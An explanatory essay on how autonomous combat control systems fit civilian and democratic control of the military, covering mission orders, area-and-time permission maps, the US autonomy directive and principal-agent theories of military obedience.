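# Autonomous Warfare and Civilian Political Control of Military AI

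## What is delegated, and what civilian control of the military means

Autonomous warfare is fighting in which software picks targets and decides when to fire, within terms people set beforehand. Civilian control of the military is the authority of elected leaders over whether, where and how the armed forces use force. The two now overlap because armed forces are beginning to give software whole missions, such as guarding a stretch of border for three days, whereas they gave older weapons one target at a time.

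In June 2026 President Trump directed the US military and national security agencies to speed up their adoption of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). By December the Pentagon was setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. An internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing the command exactly two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

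Diplomats and campaigners have mostly argued about human control, which is the ability of soldiers and commanders to understand, direct and stop a weapon. Civilian control is the power of elected civilians over those soldiers and commanders. Democratic oversight is the power of legislatures, courts and the public to learn of, judge and change what the government does with the military. A country can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

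### Software that runs a mission

A combat control system is software that directs sensors and weapons to carry out a mission, choosing and timing engagements itself within set limits. When a radar detects a drone near a border, for example, the software compares the drone with the target types its commander has allowed, checks that it is inside the permitted area, assigns an interceptor and fires. People set the mission limits before switching the system on, but gave it no instructions about this particular drone. The limits cover the area, time, target types, permitted force and stopping conditions. Engineers also want these limits for testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes that testers specify a bounded "mission and behavioral envelope" for any AI agent, much as makers of self-driving cars state the operating conditions a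 car is designed for and test it in them.

An autonomous weapon system is a narrower category, limited to weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. A combat control system may direct dozens of weapons that need no autonomy of their own. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published on the law and policy site Just Security, expects such systems to strain rules that apply to one weapon at a time, since the autonomy may come to lie in the network connecting the weapons.

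Armies have long delegated missions to people. Under "mission command", a commander states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the outcome wanted, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the Prussian army. Hepworth and colleagues think the usual phrase in the weapons debate, "meaningful human control", implies a commander who micromanages the machine, and they would replace "control" with "command". They are less sure that a machine can stand in for the subordinate, and for several principles of mission command their verdict on machines is "Yes and No". Their proposal covers the relationship between the commander and the machine, and leaves open who has authority over the commander.

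Weapons differ in how much they leave to the operator. With remote control, a pilot flies the drone and pulls the trigger. A more independent system finds targets by itself but waits for a person to approve each shot (a "human in the loop"). A supervised system fires on its own while a person watches and can veto (a "human on the loop"). An unsupervised system fires with nobody overseeing it. A combat control system is one of the last two kinds. If a person must approve every shot, the same software is a targeting aid, and nobody has delegated the mission.

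How much control humans keep over a given weapon is partly a choice. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drone can carry out an entire attack by itself and the company markets it with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each target. *Stop Saying "AI"* describes a common intermediate arrangement, "last mile" autonomy, in which the software takes over final target selection, within narrow parameters that operators have already chosen, so that jamming the radio link does not end the mission. Supervision also varies in quality. Enemark, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to a House of Lords committee, argues that human control is meaningful only if people can exercise it in time. A supervisor who has two seconds per missile during a mass attack has little practical ability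 to use a veto.

Governments disagree on which weapons count as autonomous. The US definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", including weapons whose operators can override them. The older British definition was far stricter. As Enemark quotes it, an autonomous system had to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of deciding on a course of action without depending on human oversight. Hardly anything qualified, so the Ministry of Defence could say that it neither operated nor planned to develop lethal autonomous weapons, while remaining free to buy systems that the US would have classed as autonomous. A speaker in the House of Lords similarly complained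 in April 2024 that the government's assurance is easy to give without a working definition, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024).

Enemark took the British wording to describe a highly sophisticated future AI. The wording now seems a fair description of what a combat control system is for, except that the system works within limits that people have set.

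### The chain of authority

In a democracy, the authority to use force passes down a chain. Voters elect a legislature and, directly or through it, a government. The legislature makes the rules and approves the funding, the government decides to use force and gives the order, and a commander turns the order into a plan. A combat control system adds a link to the chain, because the commander hands part of the plan to software. Reports should go back up the chain so that voters can eventually judge how force was used on their behalf.

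The historian Richard Kohn argues in *An Essay on Civilian Control of the Military* (1997) that, in principle, the military makes no decision, even about how to punish a sentry who falls asleep, unless civilian leaders have expressly or implicitly delegated it. He adds that the military must answer to the whole structure of government and not only to the president or prime minister, because answering to a legislature forces public discussion, justification of budgets and investigation of mistakes. In December 2023, a House of Lords committee in Britain similarly called for "democratic endorsement" of autonomous weapons and a larger role for Parliament in decisions about them, according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*.

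A weapon with no defects can be under full human control and still be outside civilian control. Suppose a country's cabinet has forbidden any strikes, but a colonel flies an armed drone by hand, watches the target for an hour, fires, and hits exactly what she aimed at.

Real cases are less clear, because civilians often give control away themselves. In his first term, President Trump loosened the rules of engagement (the standing instructions on when troops may fire) in Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen, or let the military decide them. He said of his officers, "They don't have to call me to get approval to go into battle." In October 2017, the American command in Afghanistan also stopped publishing casualty figures for the Afghan forces it was training. In *Paradoxes of Professionalism*, Risa Brooks (2020) uses these cases to separate civilian authority from civilian control. Officers obeyed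 the president, so his authority was intact. But civilians knew less about the fighting and directed less of it, even though humans were making the decisions to strike. Kohn's formal principle was still satisfied, because an elected leader had delegated the decisions. Brooks's test is more useful for software, because someone with the authority to approve its use will nearly always have done so.

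Conversely, a weapon that operates without human input after launch can be under close civilian control. The Israeli Harpy circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. It needs no link to an operator, but it cannot exceed a set flight time or leave set boundaries. Enemark argues that this is not meaningful human control, because people may approach the radar and nobody can be sure of being able to call off the attack. Yet if a cabinet had approved the area, the hours and the target, civilian control of the flight would be tighter than it was over many of the raids in Yemen.

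### Two orders for the same ground

Suppose two neighbouring states dispute a border zone 20 km by 20 km. In the first case, one state's government holds the zone, fears an attack, and orders its combat control system to defend it for 72 hours. This is an area defence mission, an order to stop defined threats from entering or striking a defined area for a defined time. In the second case, the neighbour's troops occupy the zone, and the same government orders the system to take it. This is a conquest mission, an order to take and hold a defined area that an opponent occupies. Both orders have the same fields.

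| Field | Order to defend the zone | Order to take the zone | Who would normally set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | The 400 square km; no strikes outside | The 400 square km, plus the routes in and any ground from which the opponent can shell it | Government approves the outer line; commander draws it on the map |
| Time | 72 hours, then off unless the government renews the order | A start time and 72 hours for the assault; no obvious end to the holding | Government |
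| Target types | Drones, missiles and armoured vehicles that enter the zone | Vehicles, guns, positions and soldiers, whether or not they have fired | Commander, with legal advisers, under rules the government approves |
| Permitted force | Interceptors and anti-vehicle weapons; no fire at people on foot | Whatever dislodges troops from trenches and buildings | Government sets the ceiling; commander assigns weapons |
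| Stopping condition | Time runs out, or commander or government recalls the system | Opponent has left and cannot return, or government calls off the attack | Government for the political end; commander for pauses and faults |

The right-hand column shows the ordinary division of labour, though countries vary in the details. Researchers already write such orders for machines. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) includes ten rules of engagement for a language model that runs a checkpoint. The model must not pursue anyone beyond the perimeter without authorisation, and it must fall back on defensive monitoring if a person's intent is ambiguous. Another rule prevents the operator's instructions from overriding the rules. Whoever writes the rules therefore has more authority over the model than the soldier operating it. Software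 of this kind could give civilians firmer control than they have over an infantry company, provided ministers write the rules. But ministers lose control, without anyone disobeying them, if a contractor writes the rules and a procurement office approves them with little scrutiny.

The defence order gives permission to use force before the event that will trigger it. The opponent's conduct then decides whether there is violence, provided the sensors do not mistake a flock of birds or an airliner for an attack. If the neighbour does not attack for three days, the system does not fire in that time. The conquest order lets the system open fire without waiting for any such event. Signing it is therefore the decision to start killing, and a legislature that wants a say must have it before the order is signed. An order to retake one's own land from an invader is a harder case, because it begins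 an assault but does not begin the war. The legal and moral case for it may be strong, but the system would still open fire on people who were not attacking at that moment.

American policy has treated defence more leniently for years. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons allowed human-supervised systems to select and engage targets, but not people, in the local defence of manned bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The 2023 revision went a little further and exempted from senior review some supervised systems that protect unmanned vehicles, again only against equipment, as Breaking Defense reported. But these permissions cover the local defence of a base or vehicle under fire, and 400 square kilometres of countryside is a much larger area.

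The conquest order is also hard to confine to its zone. Guns with a range of 30 km can hit some part of the zone from anywhere within 30 km of its edge. The zone and the land within that range cover about 5,600 square kilometres, fourteen times the area in the order. Not all of this lies on the neighbour's side, but a commander told to hold the zone will ask for permission to strike the part that does, and after taking that ground will face guns further back. The defence order can create similar pressure, since shells fall on the defended zone too and shooting back at the guns means shooting across the border. But a government can refuse to allow this and still have a defence order that makes sense, with the system stopping what crosses the border, while a force sent to hold captured ground has no natural line at which to stop.

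At 100 people per square kilometre, the zone has 40,000 inhabitants. In the defence version they already have a government, which in a democracy they can vote out if the system hits their houses. In the conquest version somebody has to police them, feed them and run their courts from the fourth day on, and none of the fields in the order covers that. They also have no vote in the state that sent the machines, so they have no say at the top of the chain of authority.

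### Who should fill in the fields

Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) gives the classic account of where political decisions end and military ones begin. In his account, elected leaders decide when and why to use force, and officers, as professionals with their own expertise, plan and run the operations without interference. In return, the officers stay out of politics. Huntington called this "objective control" and thought it produced obedient and effective armies. In *The Civil-military Problematique*, Feaver (1996) describes the underlying problem as how to have a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask but subordinate enough to do only what they authorise.

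Huntington's dividing line falls in a different place in each of the two orders. Pulling the defended line back two kilometres for better radar coverage is a technical matter, and an officer should probably decide it. Pushing the conquest line forward two kilometres may bring another village under occupation. Both changes are made in the "area" field, so a rule that let officers set that field as an operational detail would also let them decide whether to occupy the village. Morris Janowitz, Huntington's scholarly rival, held that military decisions are inherently political and that civilians and officers should make them together. His view fits the second case much better than the first.

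Kohn finds a paradox in Huntington, which is that civilians actually exercise less control as the military gains autonomy. Kohn's own standard is that the military exists "to defend society, not to define it". An order to take land decides which people the state will rule. By that standard, no officer can give such an order on his own authority, much less let it be inferred from a software setting.

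General Martin Dempsey, then America's top officer, said in 2015 that elected officials want to see options before they work out their objectives, and put the likelihood of one starting with a well-defined objective at "almost zero". Risa Brooks quotes him to show how badly Huntington's sequence fits real decisions. But a combat control system needs its stopping condition before it starts. If ministers have not decided on one, officers or engineers will draft it, and their draft will tend to be kept.

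In *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy* (2025), the law professor Rosa Brooks argues that this framework now explains less than it did. Scholars worried about generals because armies had a near-monopoly on mass coercion. Cyberattacks, disinformation and control of payment systems now let others coerce on a large scale, and a single businessman, Elon Musk, was able to hamper a planned Ukrainian attack by declining to provide his Starlink satellite service in Crimea. The line between soldier and civilian has also blurred. The CIA carries out drone strikes and private contractors guard convoys, and presidents have often chosen between these and the uniformed services in ways that exploit gaps in the duty to report to Congress. Brooks also describes how Trump dismissed a long list of senior officers in 2025. Civilians were, in her words, "most assuredly controlling the military", but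 she still thought American democracy was in serious danger.

Some of her examples, such as the freezing of federal grants, have little to do with weapons, but the ones about contractors and the CIA apply directly. A combat control system depends on the firm that maintains it, and a president could have an intelligence agency run it instead of the army. The operator might have the same screen and veto under either, but Congress might hear much less about the system if the intelligence agency ran it.

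## How the limits of an autonomous mission are set and enforced

Before a machine can carry out an order to defend 400 square kilometres for 72 hours, somebody must turn the order into settings that the machine can check on its own while its radio is jammed. Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, proposes a way to do this in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy. He thinks the rule that a person must approve every shot is "effectively dead", because jamming on the Ukrainian front cuts operators' links and attacks come so fast that operators have only seconds per target. He wants commanders to decide earlier instead, by choosing what program a weapon runs and marking on a map where and when it may run it. This is one man's proposal, but armed forces have used most of its parts for decades.

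### Older ways of limiting fire

Commanders set a "weapons control status" for air defence crews. "Weapons hold" lets crews fire only in self-defence or on a specific order, "weapons tight" only at targets they have positively identified as hostile, and "weapons free" at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. If an airliner's transponder fails and the crew cannot identify the plane, weapons tight forbids them to shoot it down, but weapons free by itself does not.

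The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, an opinion piece from the conservative Claremont Institute, argues for applying the same statuses to autonomous weapons. In a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait, where warships are large and civilian traffic would be light, the machines could operate under tight or free. In central Tehran they would be on hold, and a person would authorise each attack. The Taiwan example assumes that the declaration has cleared one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. The Tehran example changes the meaning of "hold", since a human crew on hold may still fire in self-defence. A drone has no crew to defend, so someone would have to decide whether it may fire to protect itself.

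On warships with Aegis, an American air defence system, the commander chooses among engagement "doctrines", each of which mixes levels of autonomy for different expected threats. The ship might fire on its own at an incoming missile, for example, but wait for approval before firing at an aircraft. As Carey describes it, the system acts within the chosen doctrine, and the commander does not approve every interception.

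Armies and air forces also limit fire by place and time. A kill box is a block of the map grid that a commander opens for a set period, during which aircraft may attack targets inside it without clearing each strike with the troops nearby. Nobody may shoot into a no-fire area without special permission. Carey's scheme goes further than these tools, though he presents it as one more layer on them. A pilot attacking in a kill box can skip a radio call but still has to look at the vehicle below and decide whether it is a tank. On Carey's map, the same box would also permit software to make that identification and act on it.

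### Program, map and clock

Carey argues that choosing a doctrine works on a ship because a ship is slow, mostly defensive and full of people. An attack drone may cross a village, a friendly platoon's position and empty enemy ground in a single flight. A program cautious enough for the village would leave most of the drone's autonomy unused over the empty ground, and the commander cannot switch programs in mid-flight if the link is down. Carey therefore ties the permissions to specific areas of ground.

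The commander starts by choosing a program, which covers the types of target the system may attack, the rules for attacking them and the level of autonomy. Each system has a certified rating for how well it can run each program. The commander then divides the area into cells and gives each one a risk classification, an autonomy ceiling (the most independence a system with a given rating may have there) and an expiry time. With cells one kilometre square, the 20 km by 20 km border zone would need a map of 400. Four of them might look like this, in an invented example:

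| Cell | What the staff know | Autonomy ceiling | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open field | No civilians or friendly troops at noon | System may attack armoured vehicles without approval | 2 hours |
| Village with a clinic | About 600 residents | A person approves each attack, unless the system has the highest rating | 2 hours |
| Wood | A friendly platoon is inside | No attacks | None needed |
| Ridge | No recent information | No attacks | None needed |

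Before launch, the crew loads a map that sets the drone's permissions by area and time. In flight, the drone checks its position and clock against the map, and its permissions change when it crosses a boundary or reaches a set time, without anyone sending a message. If it leaves its permitted area or its time window expires, it drops to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new permission.

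If a drone needs a person's approval to fire after its permission window closes and the link is dead, it cannot fire at all. That is a safe way for an attack drone over a village to fail. But if an interceptor battery's window closes halfway through a missile raid, the people it defends lose their protection. Commanders of defensive systems will therefore want long windows, but the longer the window, the older the information used to grant the permission. The window must also account for the weapon's flight time. If a missile takes 90 seconds to reach its target, a window that closes at 04:00 has to stop new launches at 03:58:30, or the last shots will land after the permission has expired.

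The ceiling is also less strict than it sounds, because Carey would let a system with a high enough rating choose its own targets even in a cell with a hospital. The patients' safety would then depend on whoever awarded the rating, and he does not settle who that would be.

Carey cites a related idea from David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Omand would turn the law-of-war checklist into weights that a commander assigns and the machine optimises across, with a log to ensure that responsibility falls on "the commander who set the weights". A line on a map stops a drone from firing at a tank on the far side, however valuable, but under a system of weights a valuable enough tank can outweigh the people standing near it. The law of war does call for such judgments, though a minister can check a line on a map much more easily than a weight of 0.7.

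### A boundary under jamming

Carey relies on place and time because a drone can keep track of both without a radio link. When jamming blocks satellite navigation, inertial sensors estimate how far and in which direction the drone has moved since its last reliable fix. This estimate drifts, but Carey thinks engineers can measure the drift, and would not certify a system to operate autonomously in a cell if its position error were larger than the cell could tolerate.

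Suppose the error grows by 10 m a minute and the last fix was 12 minutes ago. The drone may then be up to 120 m from where its software places it. It is certain to be inside a cell only if its estimated position is at least 120 m inside every edge. A cell less than 240 m wide has no such position, so nobody can trust the drone to act on its own there.

If the position error grows at rate *r* for time *t*, a square cell of width *w* needs a margin of *rt* along each edge. The usable share of the cell is then (1 − 2*rt*/*w*)², which falls to zero when 2*rt* reaches *w*. At 10 m per minute, a cell 1 km wide has 58% of its area left after 12 minutes and none after 50, while a cell 500 m wide has 27% left after 12 minutes and none after 25. Jamming therefore makes a map unusable sooner when its cells are small enough to separate a clinic from the trench behind it.

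The margin protects the clinic only if the software applies it. If the software treats the drone's position estimate as exact, the drone could be 40 m inside the clinic's cell when the estimate puts it 80 m outside. The margin must also cover the weapon's effects, so if the drone explodes on its target and throws fragments 50 m, the margin rises to 170 m and the smallest usable cell to 340 m.

Steady growth of 10 m a minute is also an optimistic assumption. A constant fault in an accelerometer produces a position error that grows roughly with the square of time, so 10 m after one minute becomes well over a kilometre after twelve. A certificate issued before launch is not enough, because nobody knows how long the jamming will last. The system has to keep recalculating its margin in flight. Counterfeit satellite signals are worse than jamming, because a drone that accepts a false fix shrinks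 its margin to almost nothing around the wrong position.

### What the American directive requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It mainly requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" allows for a system that fires without anyone approving the shot. The directive does not specify where such a system may operate, or set a maximum time or area for its use.

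Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a system will complete its engagements within the timeframe and geographic area that its commander and operator intend. A system that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. A jammed system cannot get that input, so it must end the engagement, which is roughly Carey's fallback. The tests must also be realistic and include opponents who adapt, and operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

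Most autonomous weapons need approval from two civilian under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a military officer, before formal development starts and again before they enter service. Software to defend the border zone would probably need both approvals, because the zone is too large for the local-defence exemption. The officials approve a type of weapon together with its intended missions, environments and targets, and a substantial change to any of these requires a new review. But a commander who stays within the approved uses does not need their approval for a particular map.

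Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the 2023 directive did not radically change the 2012 policy, and called the new text an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The directive also excludes systems that are not themselves weapons, which leaves a gap in its coverage of combat control systems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. A House committee's defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

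President Trump's June order on military AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year. In late July Just Security still described the update as pending. As of early December, the January 2023 version still seemed to be the latest available to the public, though the Pentagon may have signed an update without publishing it.

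The revision seems likely to loosen earlier restraints. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Defense Secretary Hegseth told the department in January to make its vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, which implied a reassessment of those restraints. The White House memorandum aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon that the 90-day deadline raised serious questions about whether anyone had properly analysed the risks to American troops, and asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire.

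The memorandum also requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. A drone that is out of contact and following a map loaded before launch does not meet that definition until the link returns. The revised directive will have to forbid such flights, make an exception for them, or count limits set in advance as control.

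### Whether limits set in advance are enough

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues that people still control weapons that nobody can guide or recall after launch, through the limits they set beforehand. Some limits are physical. A drone with one grenade cannot demolish an apartment block, and one with a range of five miles cannot reach a city fifty miles away. Others are choices about where and when to launch. Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but may mistake a bulldozer for a tank, so a responsible commander keeps it away from building sites and farmland, or uses it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out.

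Wood adds that defining control as a human decision about each attack would rule out missile defences that armed forces already use. He also doesn't think that bad results prove a lack of control. Someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air controls the rifle but is using it with criminal negligence. This argument is persuasive about who is to blame, but it means a weapon can be under control in Wood's sense and still kill the wrong people.

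Live supervision leaves operators too little time to step in, the problem Enemark raised. Witnesses gave Congress a similar warning in September, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* says that limits a commander sets in advance may be more effective than a last-minute intervention by an overloaded operator, but cautions that commanders rarely know fully how conditions may change after launch.

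Wood's example shows why that matters, since farmers do work at night, particularly when rain threatens the harvest. A cell's classification describes a place at one moment. A family walking at 5 km an hour crosses a one-kilometre cell in 12 minutes and could cross ten cells during a two-hour window. Fighting also makes people move, often into fields that were empty when the staff classified them. Carey objects to relying on programs alone partly because a commander may be unable to change them when it matters. His map has the same weakness once the drone is out of contact, and the expiry time is the only remedy.

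Short expiry times create a lot of work for staff. Renewing 400 cells every two hours for 72 hours would take 14,400 classifications. At five minutes each, that is 1,200 hours of work, or about 50 people working eight-hour shifts. Carey expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells and would welcome machine-drafted maps, provided that people make the decisions. He objects to operators approving targets in seconds, which he calls "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". An officer who signs off 400 machine-drafted cells every two hours could be accused of the same thing. Larger cells would reduce the work, and Carey notes that staff can choose a scale that gives people time to think, but a larger cell may contain both the clinic and the trench.

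Even a perfect map limits only the side that uses it. Once the neighbour learns where the system does not fire, it can move its guns there. It can also send decoys into the zone to make the system shoot, or respond to the loss of a tank by shelling a town 50 km away. Gallego raises a version of this risk. The United States could lose access to foreign bases and airspace after an accident with an autonomous weapon, which gives opponents a reason to cause one. By approving a map, a cabinet limits where its own weapons strike, but it still has to judge separately whether the first shot will start a wider war.

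Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) set a higher standard in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross. They start from the fact that the surroundings trigger these weapons, so the user does not know the exact target, time or place of an attack. They conclude that armed forces need a combination of limits on the weapon, control of the environment and supervision by people who can intervene. Controlling the environment can mean keeping civilians out throughout the operation, which requires much more than a map showing that none were there at one moment. A warship in empty sea can meet all of these conditions. Over a populated border zone under jamming, the commander would depend almost entirely on the map, which is not enough for a 72-hour mission.

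### Who draws the map

Wood assumes that the states and companies involved act in good faith, since rules would make no difference to those who do not. This assumption may be reasonable when the question is whether people can control a machine, but it leaves out the main difficulty of civilian control, because legislatures and courts oversee armed forces partly in case officers or ministers act in bad faith.

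In Carey's scheme, the commander draws the map. The American Mind also lets "the responsible commander" choose the status, and answers those who distrust this by arguing that the country already trusts the same officers to set the status for human crews. It proposes that the military publish its doctrine so that the public can judge the military against it. Under the Department of Defense directive, civilian officials help approve the weapon, but the time and area of its attacks follow the intentions of commanders and operators.

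The White House memorandum traces the chain of command back to "our democratic process", yet it tells the defense secretary to rewrite the directive and mentions no role for Congress. The Pentagon does plan to confer with Congress about powers for its new Autonomous Warfare Command. If no legislation follows, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo obtained by Vincent. Congress must be notified within 30 days when the Pentagon waives the directive, according to a summary of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, but the notice covers a weapon, not the map for a mission.

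None of these documents gives a legislature a role in drawing a cell, setting its ceiling or choosing when it expires. Carey's map would at least record each boundary's author, rating, timestamp and expiry. A legislature could use that record, though Carey intends it for investigators after an attack has gone wrong.

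## Political theory: delegation, obedience and the soldier who can refuse

A record of who drew each boundary restrains officers only if somebody reads it and the officers expect to be punished for what it shows. Political scientists were studying that problem long before anyone proposed putting software in charge of a border zone. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* (Blankshain, 2020) treats the chain of authority from voters to soldiers as nested delegation. At each step, the people who delegate know less than the people who act for them. A defence minister, for example, has usually never flown the aircraft used in an air strike and was not there when it dropped its bombs.

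Peter Feaver's book *Armed Servants* (2003) compares the minister's difficulty to an employer's. *Agency Theory*, an article on whether Feaver's model suits African states, explains the model at length. Civilians hire the military to protect them but cannot see everything it does, so they choose how closely to watch it and how hard to punish it. An officer who does what civilians want is "working", and one who does not is "shirking", however busy he is. A general who fights hard for a town that the cabinet told him to leave alone is shirking. So is an adviser who dislikes a mission and doubles his estimate of the troops it needs, which civilians cannot check.

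Feaver thinks it doesn't matter whether the general was right about the town. "In a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong," he writes. The principle is demanding because it would apply equally to a machine that made better decisions than the cabinet.

### When an officer keeps to the limits

Huntington relied on a professional ethic to keep officers obedient. Feaver keeps the ethic as one influence among several and adds a calculation: officers consider whether civilians will find out about a breach, and whether they will then do anything about it. In a simplified version, let *g* be what an officer gains by exceeding her limits, *p* the chance of detection and *c* the cost of the punishment. She keeps within the limits when

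*p* × *c* ≥ *g*

A commander's gain from a breach, *g*, need not be corrupt. She may want to destroy a gun that has been shelling her troops from just outside the permitted area. A sense of honour lowers *g*, because she would be ashamed of the breach even if nobody found out.

Suppose *g* is 2 and *c* is 10, in the same invented units. Then *p* must be at least 0.2 to deter the officer. If inspectors read 50 of the 1,000 engagement records that a mission produces, they have a 0.05 chance of finding a single breach. The expected punishment is 0.5, so she exceeds her limits. To deter her by reading alone, the inspectors would have to read 200 records. If she commits five breaches, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 0.23, but her gain rises to 10, and the expected punishment from a single court martial for all five is only 2.3.

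Software that compares every engagement with the mission limits might flag half of all breaches. That would raise *p* to 0.5 and the expected punishment to 5, which is more than enough. It would also leave inspectors with less to read. If 10 of the 1,000 engagements broke the limits, and the software flagged half of those and, wrongly, 2% of the rest, inspectors would have about 25 records to read, including 5 real breaches. If they instead read 50 records at random, they would find about one breach every two missions.

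The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* summarizes Feaver's point that the more effort monitoring takes, the less intrusive it is likely to be. A combat control system can log its sensor data and orders as it runs, so close monitoring takes little effort if secrecy rules let the inspectors see the logs.

An officer's obedience depends on the chance of being punished as well as the chance of being caught. Economists who use this kind of model usually assume that an employer who catches a shirker will punish him. Feaver drops this assumption because generals have prestige and political friends, and many coups began when a government tried to discipline its army. If civilians punish only three in ten of the officers they catch, the expected punishment under automatic flagging falls from 5 to 1.5, and the officer goes back to exceeding her limits. Civilians would have to punish at least four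 in ten to keep her within them.

In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) compare two American cases in which they see little doubt that a general was insubordinate. Douglas MacArthur defied Harry Truman during the Korean War, and Truman dismissed him. Colin Powell, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, scuttled Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly in the military, and served out his term. Powell received almost no punishment, even though his opposition was widely reported and so almost certain to be detected. Logging software would not have changed that, because it only helps civilians detect disobedience.

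### Disobedience by way of the settings

Software that fires a weapon has no career to advance and no troops to protect, so it has nothing to gain by exceeding its limits, though it may do so through a fault. An infantry company contains a hundred or more people with motives of their own, and a government that replaces it with a well-tested system removes most of those motives from the battlefield. Critics of autonomous weapons seldom give this argument enough weight.

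The officers and officials who configure the system still have a *g*, though, and they can gain far more from a setting than from a single shot. Suppose our officer pushes the permitted area a kilometre outwards before activation, and the system then makes 30 attacks there that the cabinet would not have wanted. At 2 units each, she gains 60. The worst available punishment would take away only 10, so even certain detection does not deter her. The automatic flagging reports no breaches, because every attack fell inside the limits she entered. She has broken a rule only if the cabinet fixed that boundary rather than leaving it to her.

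According to Feaver, civilians want more than obedience. They also want to choose which decisions to make themselves and which to leave to officers, and they want their own decisions to be "substantive rather than nominal". If a minister signs a one-page order but a contractor's engineer chooses the 200 default values behind it, the minister's decision is nominal.

The same software could therefore strengthen civilian control if ministers choose the most important settings and inspectors check the settings as well as the shots fired. Otherwise, the logs will show that the software followed its settings exactly, even though no civilian has seen them.

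Since no realistic punishment outweighs a gain of 60, civilians have to approve such settings in advance. This fits one of Feaver's six kinds of monitoring, in which civilians restrict what they delegate, for example by writing the rules of engagement themselves. Another kind rewards good conduct with lighter supervision, which officers value. With software, that reward could backfire, because the easiest way to get a clean log is to set a generous limit.

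Automation also changes who monitors the military. Feaver distinguishes "police patrols", the audits and hearings that civilians run themselves, from "fire alarms", the outsiders who complain, such as journalists, rival services and conscripts. Automatic logs make the patrols easier. But if six technicians run a battery that once needed sixty soldiers, there are 54 fewer people who might tell a reporter or a member of parliament that something is wrong, and fewer families following the war closely.

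Officers will also adapt to closer monitoring. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, argue that tacit bargaining over the resources a president commits to a crisis should become more common as new technology lets the president see more and commanders feel their autonomy disappearing. With a combat control system, the bargaining would probably be about the fields in the order. An officer who cannot quietly cross a boundary at night can argue beforehand that the radar needs the boundary two kilometres further out. The minister cannot judge that claim alone, and needs engineers who do not work for the officer or the manufacturer.

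Watching too closely also causes problems. Blankshain summarises Risa Brooks's study of planning for the aftermath of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld clearly dominated a military that resisted his reforms. Strict oversight secured compliance but also cut discussion short and narrowed the advice on offer. A ministry that treats every objection to a setting as shirking will soon stop hearing objections, including the one about the clinic.

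### What a prediction leaves undecided

Good monitoring doesn't determine what the settings should be. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, and argues that AI mainly automates prediction. Software can forecast rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet.

The same division applies to a vehicle approaching the border zone. Suppose the vehicle is either an enemy troop carrier or a bus, and the system estimates a probability *h* that it is a carrier. Let *V* be the value of stopping a carrier and *L* the loss from hitting a bus. Firing is worthwhile when *hV* is greater than (1 − *h*)*L*, so *h* must exceed *L*/(*V* + *L*). If *V* is 1 and *L* is 5, the threshold is 0.83. If *L* is 20, it is 0.95. Given an estimate of 0.9, the system fires in the first case but not in the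 second. The sensors and code are the same in both cases, and better radar would not help determine whether *L* should be 5 or 20.

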